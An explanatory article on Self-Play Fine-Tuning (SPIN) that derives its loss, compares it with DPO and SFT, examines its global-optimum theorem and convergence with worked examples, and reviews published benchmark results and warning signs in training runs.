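# Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) and its global-optimum theorem

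## How SPIN trains a model, step by step

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a method for improving a language model with data it has already trained on. The model writes its own answers to the prompts in an existing dataset, and training then makes the dataset's answers more probable relative to the model's own. The updated model answers the prompts again, and the cycle repeats. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) presented SPIN at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They concluded that a weak model can improve without further human-annotated data, based on a theorem about where the process stops and on benchmark gains for a model with seven billion parameters.

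### Training on examples and training on preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. We write this product as p_θ(y|x), where θ denotes the model's parameters.

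Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example answers and raises their probability. If the examples come from a target distribution p_data, SFT minimises

L_SFT(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y|x)],

where E is an average over the prompts and over answers y from p_data. This is closely tied to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = E over y from p of [log p(y) − log q(y)].

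KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The SFT loss and KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) differ only by a term that does not involve θ, so minimising one minimises the other, as *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) both note. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough model, SFT alone would therefore reach p_data, which is also SPIN's target. The case for SPIN has to rest on how it performs with a finite dataset. Chen and colleagues noticed that, in that setting, a model fresh from SFT still gave visibly worse answers than the examples, and a further epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT did not close the gap.

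Developers usually train next on preference pairs, which require a judge to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged the answers behind about 62,000 such pairs for the model that Chen and colleagues used as their main comparison. SPIN also trains on pairs, but it makes them without a judge.

### Deriving the loss from a two-player game

Both players are versions of the same language model. The opponent, p_t, is the model from the end of the previous round, and it generates answers. The main player is the model being trained in the current round to distinguish those answers from the dataset's. Chen and colleagues call each round an iteration and count from 0, so the opponent in iteration 0 is the original SFT model. SPIN resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and a second learns to detect them, except that SPIN has no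 second network.

Start with the main player. It needs a score f(x, y) that comes out high on dataset answers and low on the opponent's. Writing y for a dataset answer and y′ for the opponent's answer to the same prompt, the obvious aim is to make the average gap E[f(x, y) − f(x, y′)] as large as possible. Chen and colleagues generalise this a little and minimise

E[ℓ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))],

where ℓ is any decreasing convex function. Choosing the linear loss ℓ(t) = −t gives back the plain gap. The trouble with the linear choice is that it has no floor: training can go on lowering the loss for ever by driving the scores of the opponent's answers towards minus infinity. For their experiments they therefore chose the logistic loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)), which never falls below zero and flattens out as the gap grows. It equals 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4.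 A pair that the model already separates well has little further influence. (The logistic loss does still fall, very slowly, as the gap grows without limit, so it restrains runaway scores and does not rule them out.)

Now the opponent. Given the score f, the next opponent should write answers that f rates highly, without straying too far from the current one. Chen and colleagues look for the distribution p that maximises

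E over y from p of [f(x, y)] − λ KL(p ‖ p_t).

The number λ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

p̂(y|x) = p_t(y|x) exp(f(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. To check it, rewrite the objective as λ log Z(x) − λ KL(p ‖ p̂). Only the second term depends on p, and it is at its best, zero, when p equals p̂. The formula also makes the role of λ concrete. Take two answers whose scores differ by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the update multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7; with λ at 5, by about 1.02.

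So far there are two objects to train, a score and a model. The third step merges them. Solving the formula for f gives

f(x, y) = λ log(p̂(y|x) / p_t(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. This leaves the log-ratio score, λ log(p_θ(y|x) / p_t(y|x)), which measures how much more probable an answer has become since the last round, on a log scale. Chen and colleagues don't show this step, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) spells out the same algebra for a different purpose.

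Chen and colleagues then restrict the main player to scores of this form. Each candidate score is now defined by a language model, so training the score means training that model. The restriction also ensures that p̂, which in general need not match any setting of the parameters, does match one. Substituting the trained log-ratio score into the opponent's formula gives the trained model itself, so updating the opponent only requires copying the parameters.

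Substituting the log-ratio score into the main player's objective gives the SPIN loss:

L_SPIN = E[ℓ(λ log(p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)) − λ log(p_θ(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)))].

In code, the subtraction belongs inside ℓ. Wang and colleagues print the formula as a difference of two ℓ terms, which is a different objective unless ℓ is linear.

With the logistic loss, each gradient step raises the log-probability of y and lowers that of y′. The weight on this update starts at one half and shrinks as the gap grows, to about 0.12 at a gap of 2. Because the loss depends only on changes since the last round, a dataset answer can become more probable relative to the opponent's answer and still be the less probable of the two. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports this in iterations 1 and 2 of a SPIN run.

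### One round, with an example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the most popular form of transport for Southampton commuters. The steps below apply their algorithm to that prompt.

1. Take the prompts and answers of the SFT dataset. For the Southampton question, the dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about current data, then names buses as the historical favourite and mentions trains and taxis.
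2. Let the current model, p_t, write one answer to each prompt. On Southampton it produced a fluent set of figures: 55% of commuters by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. Chen and colleagues suspect that it made them up.
3. Pair each dataset answer y with the model's answer y′. The dataset's answer always takes the preferred place, and nobody compares the two.
4. Train a copy of the model on these pairs to minimise the SPIN loss, keeping p_t fixed for reference. At the first update the copy and p_t are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Suppose that later in the round the log-probability of the dataset's Southampton answer has risen by 5 and that of the invented percentages has fallen by 5. With λ at 0.1 the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, and the loss on this pair is down to 0.313.
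5. Make the trained copy the new opponent and go back to step 2, for as many rounds as planned.

At the next iteration, the model's answer to the Southampton question contained no percentages. It began with a disclaimer like the dataset's, then described buses, trains and ferries, with some remarks on cycling and private cars.

The loss does not measure factual accuracy. The percentages lost probability because the opponent generated them and the dataset's answer had nothing like them, and a correct statistic would have lost probability for the same reason. The new answer is not simply a copy of the dataset's answer, since it is longer and also mentions ferries. The authors picked this one example, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about typical answers.

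### Settings and costs

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, Hugging Face's fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B. It had been fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from UltraChat200k, keeping only the first exchange of each dialogue. They ran four iterations on a machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs.

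| | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Epochs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak learning rate | 5e-7 | 5e-7 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 |
| λ (β in the code) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Generation time | 1.45 h | 1.45 h | 1.45 h | 1.45 h |
| Training time | 4.32 h | 8.64 h | 8.64 h | 8.64 h |

Every iteration used a batch size of 64, a maximum length of 2,048 tokens and the RMSProp optimiser, with no weight decay and a warm-up over the first 10% of steps. The whole run took about 36 hours, or 288 GPU-hours, with far more of that time spent on training than on generation. Chen and colleagues say the training step takes about as much compute as SFT or DPO. This is a fair comparison for DPO, but it seems to understate SPIN's compute relative to SFT, since each SPIN example involves two answers and needs the opponent's probabilities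 as well as the model's.

The number of pairs doubles after iteration 0 because each later round trains on the previous round's synthetic answers along with the new ones. Chen and colleagues give no reason for this, but the older answers may keep the model from returning to mistakes it has just stopped making. Reusing them departs from the derivation, because the loss assumes that every y′ comes from the current opponent, and from iteration 1 onwards half come from the previous one.

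The SPIN paper uses two epochs per iteration because most of the gain within iteration 0 came in the first two, and further epochs did not match the result of starting a new iteration. It lowers the learning rate for the last two iterations because the run is nearing its end, and raises λ in the last one because the model is by then close to convergence. At λ = 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two answers must shift apart by a total of 10 to create a score gap of 1. At λ = 5.0, a shift of 0.2 is enough, so the loss flattens out after a much smaller change to the model.

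The code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released runs each round as three commands, which generate the answers, convert them into pairs and fine-tune the model. It generates all of a round's answers before training begins, so iteration 0 makes about 1,560 updates against answers from a fixed model. This keeps the procedure simple but lets the answers become slightly out of date. The public copy of zephyr-7b-sft-full has changed since the experiments, so a faithful replication has to load the older revision specified in the code's instructions. The default configuration could also mislead anyone replicating the work, because it lists three epochs, while the paper and the model card for the last iteration, UCLA-AGI's *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter3*, list two.

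*Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*, NVIDIA's guide to its own implementation, recommends starting with a single iteration of one epoch on 50,000 examples, which worked better in NVIDIA's tests than the full schedule. Later iterations tended to overfit quickly at λ = 0.1, and raising λ didn't help enough to make them worthwhile. The guide lists as a possible cause that NVIDIA's version does not carry over the previous round's answers. If so, much of the benefit of later iterations depends on carrying them over, the one setting that Chen and colleagues leave unexplained. The guide's other findings largely agree with theirs. A batch size of 64 suits a seven-billion-parameter model and larger batches hurt it, while a constant learning rate of 3e-7 or 4e-7 does about as well as the declining one.

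### How close SPIN is to DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method that Rafailov and colleagues devised for training on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They begin from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which each answer has a hidden reward r and a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). They then express the reward as a log-ratio between the trained model and a fixed reference model p_ref, by the algebra described above. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

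L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(p_θ(y_w|x)/p_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(p_θ(y_l|x)/p_ref(y_l|x)))].

Since −log σ(t) is the logistic loss ℓ(t), the DPO loss has the same form as the SPIN loss, with β in place of λ, the reference model in place of the opponent, and the preferred and rejected answers in place of the dataset's and the opponent's. Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different, pointing out that SPIN also admits other losses, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t). Zeng and colleagues describe the version that Chen and colleagues ran more plainly, as building a synthetic preference dataset in each iteration and running DPO on it. A standard DPO trainer can run this version, provided that one regenerates the rejected answers and resets the reference model at the start of every round.

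SPIN labels each answer only by whether it came from the dataset or the model, whereas in DPO someone compares the two answers and may prefer either. If the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, SPIN training still makes that answer less likely, which is why *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) classifies the method as imitation.

The name SPIN has since been applied to procedures without this property. *Recipe* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes a "SPIN" recipe for the training library verl, in which the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and a rule picks the better one. This is DPO with newly generated pairs and a judge, and it has no fixed dataset of answers to converge on. In the original SPIN, the dataset is the only standard. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, the label on a pair carries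 no information and the main player has nothing left to learn.

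## What the global-optimum theorem proves and assumes

Chen and colleagues turn this stopping condition into a theorem about the SPIN loss. They assume that ℓ is convex, that it never increases, and that its slope at zero is negative. They also assume realizability, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p_data exactly. Their Theorem 5.2 then has two halves:

- **Sufficiency.** If p_t = p_data, the current parameters θ_t are a global minimum of the SPIN loss for every λ ≥ 0.
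- **Necessity.** If p_t ≠ p_data, there is some λ for which θ_t is not a global minimum.

The conditions on ℓ are easy to meet, and the logistic, hinge, linear and exponential, exp(−t), losses all satisfy them. Realizability is much harder to verify. Nobody knows whether any setting of a seven-billion-parameter network's weights reproduces the distribution behind the answers in UltraChat200k.

### Why the target is a resting point

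Suppose that p_t = p_data. Then y and y′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them makes no difference on average. For any candidate θ, let d be the log-ratio score of y minus that of y′. Swapping the answers turns d into −d, which gives

L_SPIN(θ) = ½ E[ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d)] ≥ ℓ(0).

This is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function at two points is at least its value at their midpoint. Here the midpoint is zero. The current parameters attain this bound because every log-ratio is zero at θ_t, so no other parameters can give a lower loss.

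Chen and colleagues then conclude that the next model equals the current one. This requires slightly more than they assume, because other parameters might achieve the same loss. With the linear loss, ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is zero for any score gap d, so every model ties with the current one. With the hinge loss, every model whose score gaps stay between −1 and 1 ties. The logistic loss, which the experiments use, is strictly convex, so a tie requires d = 0 for every pair of answers. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must then have changed by the same factor, which is one because probabilities add up to one. The model's distribution therefore stays the same under the logistic loss.

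### Why there is no other

Now suppose that p_t ≠ p_data. To show that θ_t is not a global minimum, it is enough to find one model with a lower loss, and the proof uses the target itself. By realizability, some parameters θ* reproduce p_data. Their loss depends on λ:

g(λ) = E[ℓ(λ log(p_data(y|x)/p_t(y|x)) − λ log(p_data(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)))].

At λ = 0 this equals ℓ(0), which is also the loss of the unchanged model. The slope there is

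g′(0) = ℓ′(0) [KL(p_data ‖ p_t) + KL(p_t ‖ p_data)].

Two KL divergences appear because y is drawn from p_data and y′ from p_t. Both are positive and ℓ′(0) is negative, so g decreases at first as λ increases from 0. The target therefore has a lower loss than the current model when λ is small enough.

The theorem puts no number on "small enough", which is awkward for anyone who has to choose λ before training. For the logistic loss, a lemma from the proof of the next theorem fills the gap. Lemma C.2 drops the restriction to log-ratio scores and asks which score f gives the lowest loss of all. The answer is f(x, y) = log(p_data(y|x)/p_t(y|x)), plus any term that depends only on the prompt, and the lowest loss is

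log 2 − JSD(p₊ ‖ p₋).

p₊ is the distribution of pairs with the dataset's answer first and the opponent's second, and p₋ is the same with the order reversed. (The printed lemma gives both the same formula, but the proof uses the reversed order for p₋.) JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from p₊ and from p₋ to their midpoint. It is zero only when the opponent matches the data.

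At λ = 1, the score inside g is this best score, so g is at its lowest there, and g(1) is below g(0) whenever the model differs from the target. Since g is convex, it lies on or below the line from g(0) to g(1). So g(λ) is below g(0) for every λ above 0 and up to 1, however far the model is from the target. The experiments use λ = 0.1 in the first three iterations, which is inside this range, and 5.0 in the last, which is outside it.

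### What one exact round does

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The target gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current model gives each 0.5. Half of all pairs then contain the same answer twice. In another 40%, the dataset's answer is A and the opponent's is B, and in the remaining 10% the answers are reversed.

An unchanged model has a loss of 0.693. A model that matched the target would have a loss of 0.674 at λ = 0.1, 0.597 at λ = 1 and 1.040 at λ = 5. By Lemma C.2, 0.597 is the lowest possible loss. At λ = 0.1, matching the target therefore lowers the loss but doesn't minimize it. At λ = 5, matching the target raises the loss, and a smaller step is needed to lower it.

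Theorem 5.4 locates the minimum. If ℓ is the logistic loss, θ_{t+1} is a global minimum of the SPIN loss, and the model can represent the distribution on the right, then

p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) (p_data(y|x)/p_t(y|x))^(1/λ).

The proof considers each pair of answers, y and y′, in both orders. Let a be the probability that y comes from the dataset and y′ from the opponent, and b the probability of the reverse. The pair contributes aℓ(d) + bℓ(−d), which is lowest at d = log(a/b). This gives the best score in Lemma C.2, and setting the log-ratio score equal to it, up to a constant for each prompt, gives the formula. The realizability condition now requires that the model be able to represent each round's updated distribution, which equals p_data only when λ = 1.

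The target's log-odds, log(p(A)/p(B)), are log 4, or about 1.386, and the model's start at 0. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that each exact round multiplies the gap between the two by 1 − 1/λ. The table shows the model's probability of A, whose target is 0.8.

| λ | Gap multiplied by | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
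| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

At λ = 1 the model reaches the target in one step. At larger values it approaches the target from one side. At λ = 0.5 it overshoots by as much as it was short, then returns to its starting point, and keeps alternating between the two. At λ = 0.1 the first round makes A about a million times as likely as B, and the second makes B about 10^48 times as likely as A. The same multiplier applies to every pair of answers, however many answers there are, so a model that starts away from the target converges under exact updates only if λ is above 1/2.

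Convergence depends on both the direction and the size of each update. Chen and colleagues infer from the same formula that the process converges to the target, since an update tends to raise the probability of answers to which the model assigns too little and lower that of answers to which it assigns too much. They are right about the direction, but at λ = 0.1, the value used in most of the SPIN experiments, the exact step is far too big.

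The table is calculated from the theorem, and real training stops far short of the exact minimum, so the table doesn't show that their run diverged. Each iteration was short and used a low learning rate, and the benchmark scores rose and levelled off instead of swinging back and forth. The learning rate and the early stop probably did more than λ to limit how far the model moved. If so, training every round to its exact minimum at λ = 0.1 would produce a worse model, even though it would meet the theorem's assumptions more closely.

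Reusing the previous round's answers, which *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) calls a two-step averaging trick, changes the exact update too, replacing p_t inside the bracket with the average of the two latest models. Suppose the current model gives A its target probability of 0.8 and the one before gave it 0.5. The rejected answers now contain A only 65% of the time, and an exact round at λ = 1 moves A's probability from 0.8 to about 0.90. With reused answers, the model stays at the target only once two models in a row have matched it.

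### Resting at the target and getting there

Theorem 5.2 describes where the process can stop but does not prove that it will. In the example, the model never stops at λ = 0.5, which is consistent with the theorem. Chen and colleagues blur the distinction between stopping points and convergence when they write, in discussing the method's limitations, that SPIN converges if and only if the model's distribution matches p_data. Convergence needs a separate argument, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* gives two such arguments.

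The simpler result assumes exact updates, the logistic loss and λ of at least 1. Each round then multiplies KL(p_data ‖ p_t) by at most 1 − 1/λ, so the divergence shrinks to zero geometrically. In the two-answer example at λ = 2, the first round must at least halve the divergence, and it actually reduces it from 0.193 to 0.044. The proof does not extend to λ = 0.1.

The paper's main convergence theorem treats training as a game between a model and a scorer. The scorer looks for a score that is higher on the dataset's answers than on the model's, and the model tries to close that difference. After K rounds, take the average of all the models and the average of all the scores. The theorem bounds the duality gap, which measures how much either side could still gain by changing its play against the other's average. If the target is among the available models, the duality gap is at least as large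 as the biggest difference that any permitted score can find between the dataset and the averaged model. A small gap therefore means that no permitted score can separate the two by much. The bound is of order

(D + B) R² / √K,

where R is the largest score allowed, D bounds the KL divergence from the target to any available model, and B bounds how far apart the scores themselves can be. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

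The theorem's conditions differ greatly from SPIN as people run it. The theorem requires the linear loss, scores that never exceed R, and an extra penalty that keeps each round's score close to the previous round's. It also requires λ to grow with √K. SPIN puts no limit on its scores, so R can be arbitrarily large and the bound gives no useful guarantee for SPIN.

The guarantee also covers the average of the models, but a developer keeps the last one. For example, in the λ = 0.5 row of the table, the model alternates between 0.5 and 0.941 without settling, while the average is 0.72, which is closer to 0.8 than either value. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* leaves convergence of the last model to future work and acknowledges that realizability may fail in practice.

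### Does the loss become constant at the target?

Wang and colleagues object that SPIN is unstable at the point where it should converge. They argue that when the model's answer is identical to the dataset's (y′ = y), the two scores cancel for any parameters, so the loss is constant and every model is optimal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* repeats the argument, and both papers use it to motivate replacements for the SPIN loss.

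The argument confuses equal distributions with identical answers. A model that matches the target draws its answers from the same distribution as the dataset, but the two answers in a pair can still differ. In the example, a model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 produces the same answer as the dataset 68% of the time. The other 32% of pairs still penalise any change in those probabilities. If the model moves from 0.8 to 0.9 at λ = 1, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.719. Two independently drawn long free-form answers are hardly ever the same, so nearly every pair contributes to such a penalty.

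The objection holds in some cases. The linear loss is constant at the target, as the proof of sufficiency showed. Any loss is also constant there when each prompt has only one possible answer, and a task with short, fixed answers may come close to that. The objection also holds for the formula that Wang and colleagues print for SPIN, which applies ℓ to each score separately. When both answers come from the same distribution, the two terms have the same average and cancel for every model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* prints the correct formula. With that formula, the objection fails if the loss is logistic and the target gives every answer some probability.

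A weaker version of the objection still holds. Near the target, the penalty for drifting shrinks roughly with the square of λ. At λ = 0.1, the same drift from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the loss by only about 0.0003. The loss has a unique minimum in theory, but noise from a finite batch of pairs could easily outweigh a slope this small. This may contribute to the instability that both papers measured, and it is another reason to raise λ late in a run, as Chen and colleagues did.

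### One answer per prompt

Every loss so far averages over all the answers that the target and the opponent could give. An actual run has only one dataset answer for each prompt and, in the first iteration, one model answer. This undermines the proof of sufficiency, which relies on every pair of answers being equally likely in either order.

Suppose the model has reached the target of 0.8 and 0.2, but the dataset happens to contain B for this prompt and the model generates A. Training uses only that pair, so it can keep lowering the loss by making B more likely and A less likely. As B's probability approaches one, the loss on the pair approaches zero. A flexible enough model could memorise every training pair with two different answers this way, taking the loss on those pairs almost to zero even though it started at the target. The average loss over fresh pairs, however, cannot fall below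 log 2 − JSD(p₊ ‖ p₋), which is 0.693 for an opponent at the target.

If p_data is the dataset itself, which has one answer per prompt, a model matches it exactly only by giving that answer every time. If p_data is the wider distribution behind the dataset, the theorem concerns a loss that nobody can compute, and Chen and colleagues do not bound the difference between that loss and the loss on the dataset. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for all 50,000 prompts and trains only briefly, which limits memorising, but neither is part of the theorem.

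### The same optimum as SFT

SPIN shares its optimum with SFT, and the two methods are also close at the start of a round. At the first update every pair has the same weight, which is one half for the logistic loss. The average gradient of log p_θ(y′|x) over the model's own answers is zero, because probabilities always add up to one. The opponent's answers therefore drop out of the expected gradient when they all come from the current model, leaving

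∇L_SPIN = (λ/2) ∇L_SFT.

On average, the first step of such a round points in exactly the same direction as a step of SFT. The methods diverge later, as the model moves away from the opponent and the weights on the pairs begin to differ. The particular answers the opponent generated also make the methods differ, because the effects of those answers cancel only on average.

The theorem covers neither limited data nor incomplete training, so it cannot explain an advantage over SFT.

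## How to tell whether a SPIN run worked

Only experiments can establish whether SPIN has an advantage over SFT. Published tests of SPIN rely mostly on benchmark scores, which show whether a model got better at certain tasks but not whether it came closer to the target distribution.

### The 2024 results and their controls

Chen and colleagues tested every iteration on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. These cover science questions (ARC), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), commonsense inference (Winogrande and HellaSwag), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects (MMLU). The last two columns show controls that start from the same SFT model. One adds another epoch of SFT, and the other applies DPO to the 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 judged.

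| | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 57.76 | 63.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 44.39 | 55.19 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 75.77 | 72.61 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 25.85 | 33.43 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 81.69 | 84.44 |
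| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 57.89 | 58.52 |
| **Average** | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 57.23 | 61.31 |

The average rose by five points, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the gain. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues measured 37.68 for the original Mistral-7B, before any fine-tuning on UltraChat200k. If the scores are comparable, SFT lowered the model's score by about 11 points and SPIN recovered most of that loss. The TruthfulQA gain appears to be an improvement on the original Mistral-7B, which scored only 42.62.

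The extra epoch of SFT lowered the average, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that SFT could get nothing more out of the data. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports, by contrast, that more SFT on all of UltraChat200k raised the GSM8K score of zephyr-7b-sft-full from 25.85 to 42.25, higher than SPIN reached in either paper. The conflict may come from different training settings, but it weakens the main argument for SPIN, which is that SFT stops helping.

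SPIN overtook DPO at iteration 1 without using a judge. Applying DPO after SPIN's iteration 3 raised the TruthfulQA score by another five points, to 60.07. Chen and colleagues report the new average across the six tests as 64.05, but the scores they print average 64.74, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that iterating is necessary, because extra epochs within iteration 0 did not match iteration 1. However, in a new iteration the model generates new answers and the current model becomes the reference in the loss, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

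On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 by iteration 2. Chen and colleagues call this comparable to DPO, but *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.34 for its DPO-trained model. GPT-4 had also judged that model's training pairs, which may have raised its MT-Bench score. Different groups also report different MT-Bench scores for the same model. The model card for Argilla's *zephyr-7b-spin-iter3-v0* lists 6.34 for the starting model, which Chen and colleagues put at 5.94.

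None of these tests measures the distance between the model and p_data, and Chen and colleagues do not report it. They interpret the shrinking gains, from 2.66 points in iteration 0 to 0.19 in iteration 3, as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value at iteration 2 and raised λ fiftyfold at iteration 3. Smaller steps would have produced the same levelling-off however far the model was from p_data.

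### Later tests

Argilla repeated the experiment with far less data. It used 1,800 prompts curated by volunteers, with answers from Mistral Large, according to *Community and Data Quality Are More For Alignment*, a post announcing the project. MT-Bench rose from 6.34 to 6.77 over four iterations. Argilla says this matches SPIN, and the final score does, but the gain is about half as large, 0.43 against 0.84, because the starting score was higher.

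The other tests come from researchers who propose replacements for SPIN's loss, so they have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than SPIN. The table gives average scores, with each paper's own method in the last column. The averages for Qwen3 and the Mistral-7B model beside it are computed from the four test scores that *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* reports over five random seeds.

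| Paper and starting model | Tests | Start | SFT | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round | Own method, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Mistral-7B | 10 | 48.42 | – | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 (SPACE) |
| Wang and colleagues: Zephyr SFT | 10 | 44.88 | – | 48.25 | 47.26 | 49.00 (SPACE) |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*: Mistral-7B | 10 | 42.51 | 44.17 | 42.60 | 42.32 | 45.02 (T-SPIN) |
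| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*: Zephyr SFT | 10 | 38.56 | 42.01 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 43.47 (T-SPIN) |
| *Adversarial Imitator*: Qwen3-4B | 4 | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 64.78 | 66.67 (SPIF) |
| *Adversarial Imitator*: Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.47 | 65.53 (SPIF) |
| *Adversarial Imitator*: Qwen3-14B | 4 | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.44 | 73.35 | 74.02 (SPIF) |

The results of a SPIN run depend heavily on the starting model. Wang and colleagues (SPACE, NeurIPS 2025) saw almost no improvement from SPIN when they started with the untuned Mistral-7B. The averages over five iterations were 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57. SPIN was designed to follow SFT, and an untuned model often fails to answer at all. In an example from *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, a model asked for a thank-you card produced a list of ten questions about the organisation. A model can learn to avoid such text while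 learning little about good answers.

Their run on the Zephyr SFT model is closer to the original experiment and largely confirms it. On the six tests that Chen and colleagues used, the SPIN average rises from 57.39 to 61.18 by iteration 2, a gain of 3.8 points compared with 4.8 in the original at the same stage. It then falls to 60.21 by iteration 4, whereas the original run ended at iteration 3 with a small rise.

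*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* found SPIN about level with SFT after three rounds on all three models. That comparison uses ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and omits the two tests that produced most of the original SPIN run's gain. On the same four tests, the original run gained only 1.7 points, close to the 1.5 and 1.3 that SPIN gained on the two smaller models in this paper. On GSM8K, reported separately, SPIN beat SFT by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B.

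SPIN's gains are reasonably well supported, but its lead over SFT is much less certain. The fairest comparison may be in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, where SFT on 50,000 examples, the same number SPIN used, raised the Zephyr model's score to 40.65. SPIN's best round scored half a point higher, and its last round scored almost the same as SFT.

### Warning signs

A benchmark score that peaks and then falls is the most obvious sign of trouble, and it happened in both of the Zephyr runs above, but a fall in one run is weak evidence. Yibo Wang is the first author of both papers, and their SPIN scores at iteration 2 are identical on all eight tests they share, so both runs probably continued from the same model. Two iterations later, the runs scored 11.75 and 22.88 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. That difference alone moves a ten-test average by more than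 a point, which is more than either average fell from its peak.

Quantities that the training code already records, such as the probability of the dataset's answers, can give an earlier warning. The SPIN loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it is the same whether the dataset's answer gains 5 in log-probability and the model's answer loses 5, or the dataset's answer loses 5 and the model's loses 15. In iteration 0, Wang and colleagues saw the dataset's answers become less probable while the margin, the average gap between the scores, kept growing. A growing margin therefore doesn't show that the model is learning to produce answers like the dataset's, so the two scores are worth plotting separately.

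Argilla's records show both patterns. In iteration 1, the average score was 1.30 for the dataset's answers and −5.44 for the generated ones, according to Argilla's *zephyr-7b-spin-iter1-v0*. In iteration 3, the averages were −2.92 and −29.70. These scores are multiplied by λ, which the logged values imply was 0.1 in iteration 1 and 5 in iteration 3. Dividing by λ shows that the dataset's answers gained an average of 13 in log-probability in iteration 1 and lost only 0.6 in iteration 3.

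Another sign is that the dataset's answers become less likely than the model's own, as *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reported. In nearly half of its pairs at iteration 1, the dataset's answer had the higher score but the lower probability. At the target, both kinds of answer would have the same average log-probability, so a lasting difference in either direction suggests that the model doesn't match the dataset. Length complicates the comparison, because each extra token usually lowers the log-probability of the whole answer. In Argilla's iteration 3, the dataset's answers had a higher log-probability than the generated ones (−278 against −702), perhaps because the generated answers were much longer. Sampling settings that favour probable tokens also distort the comparison.

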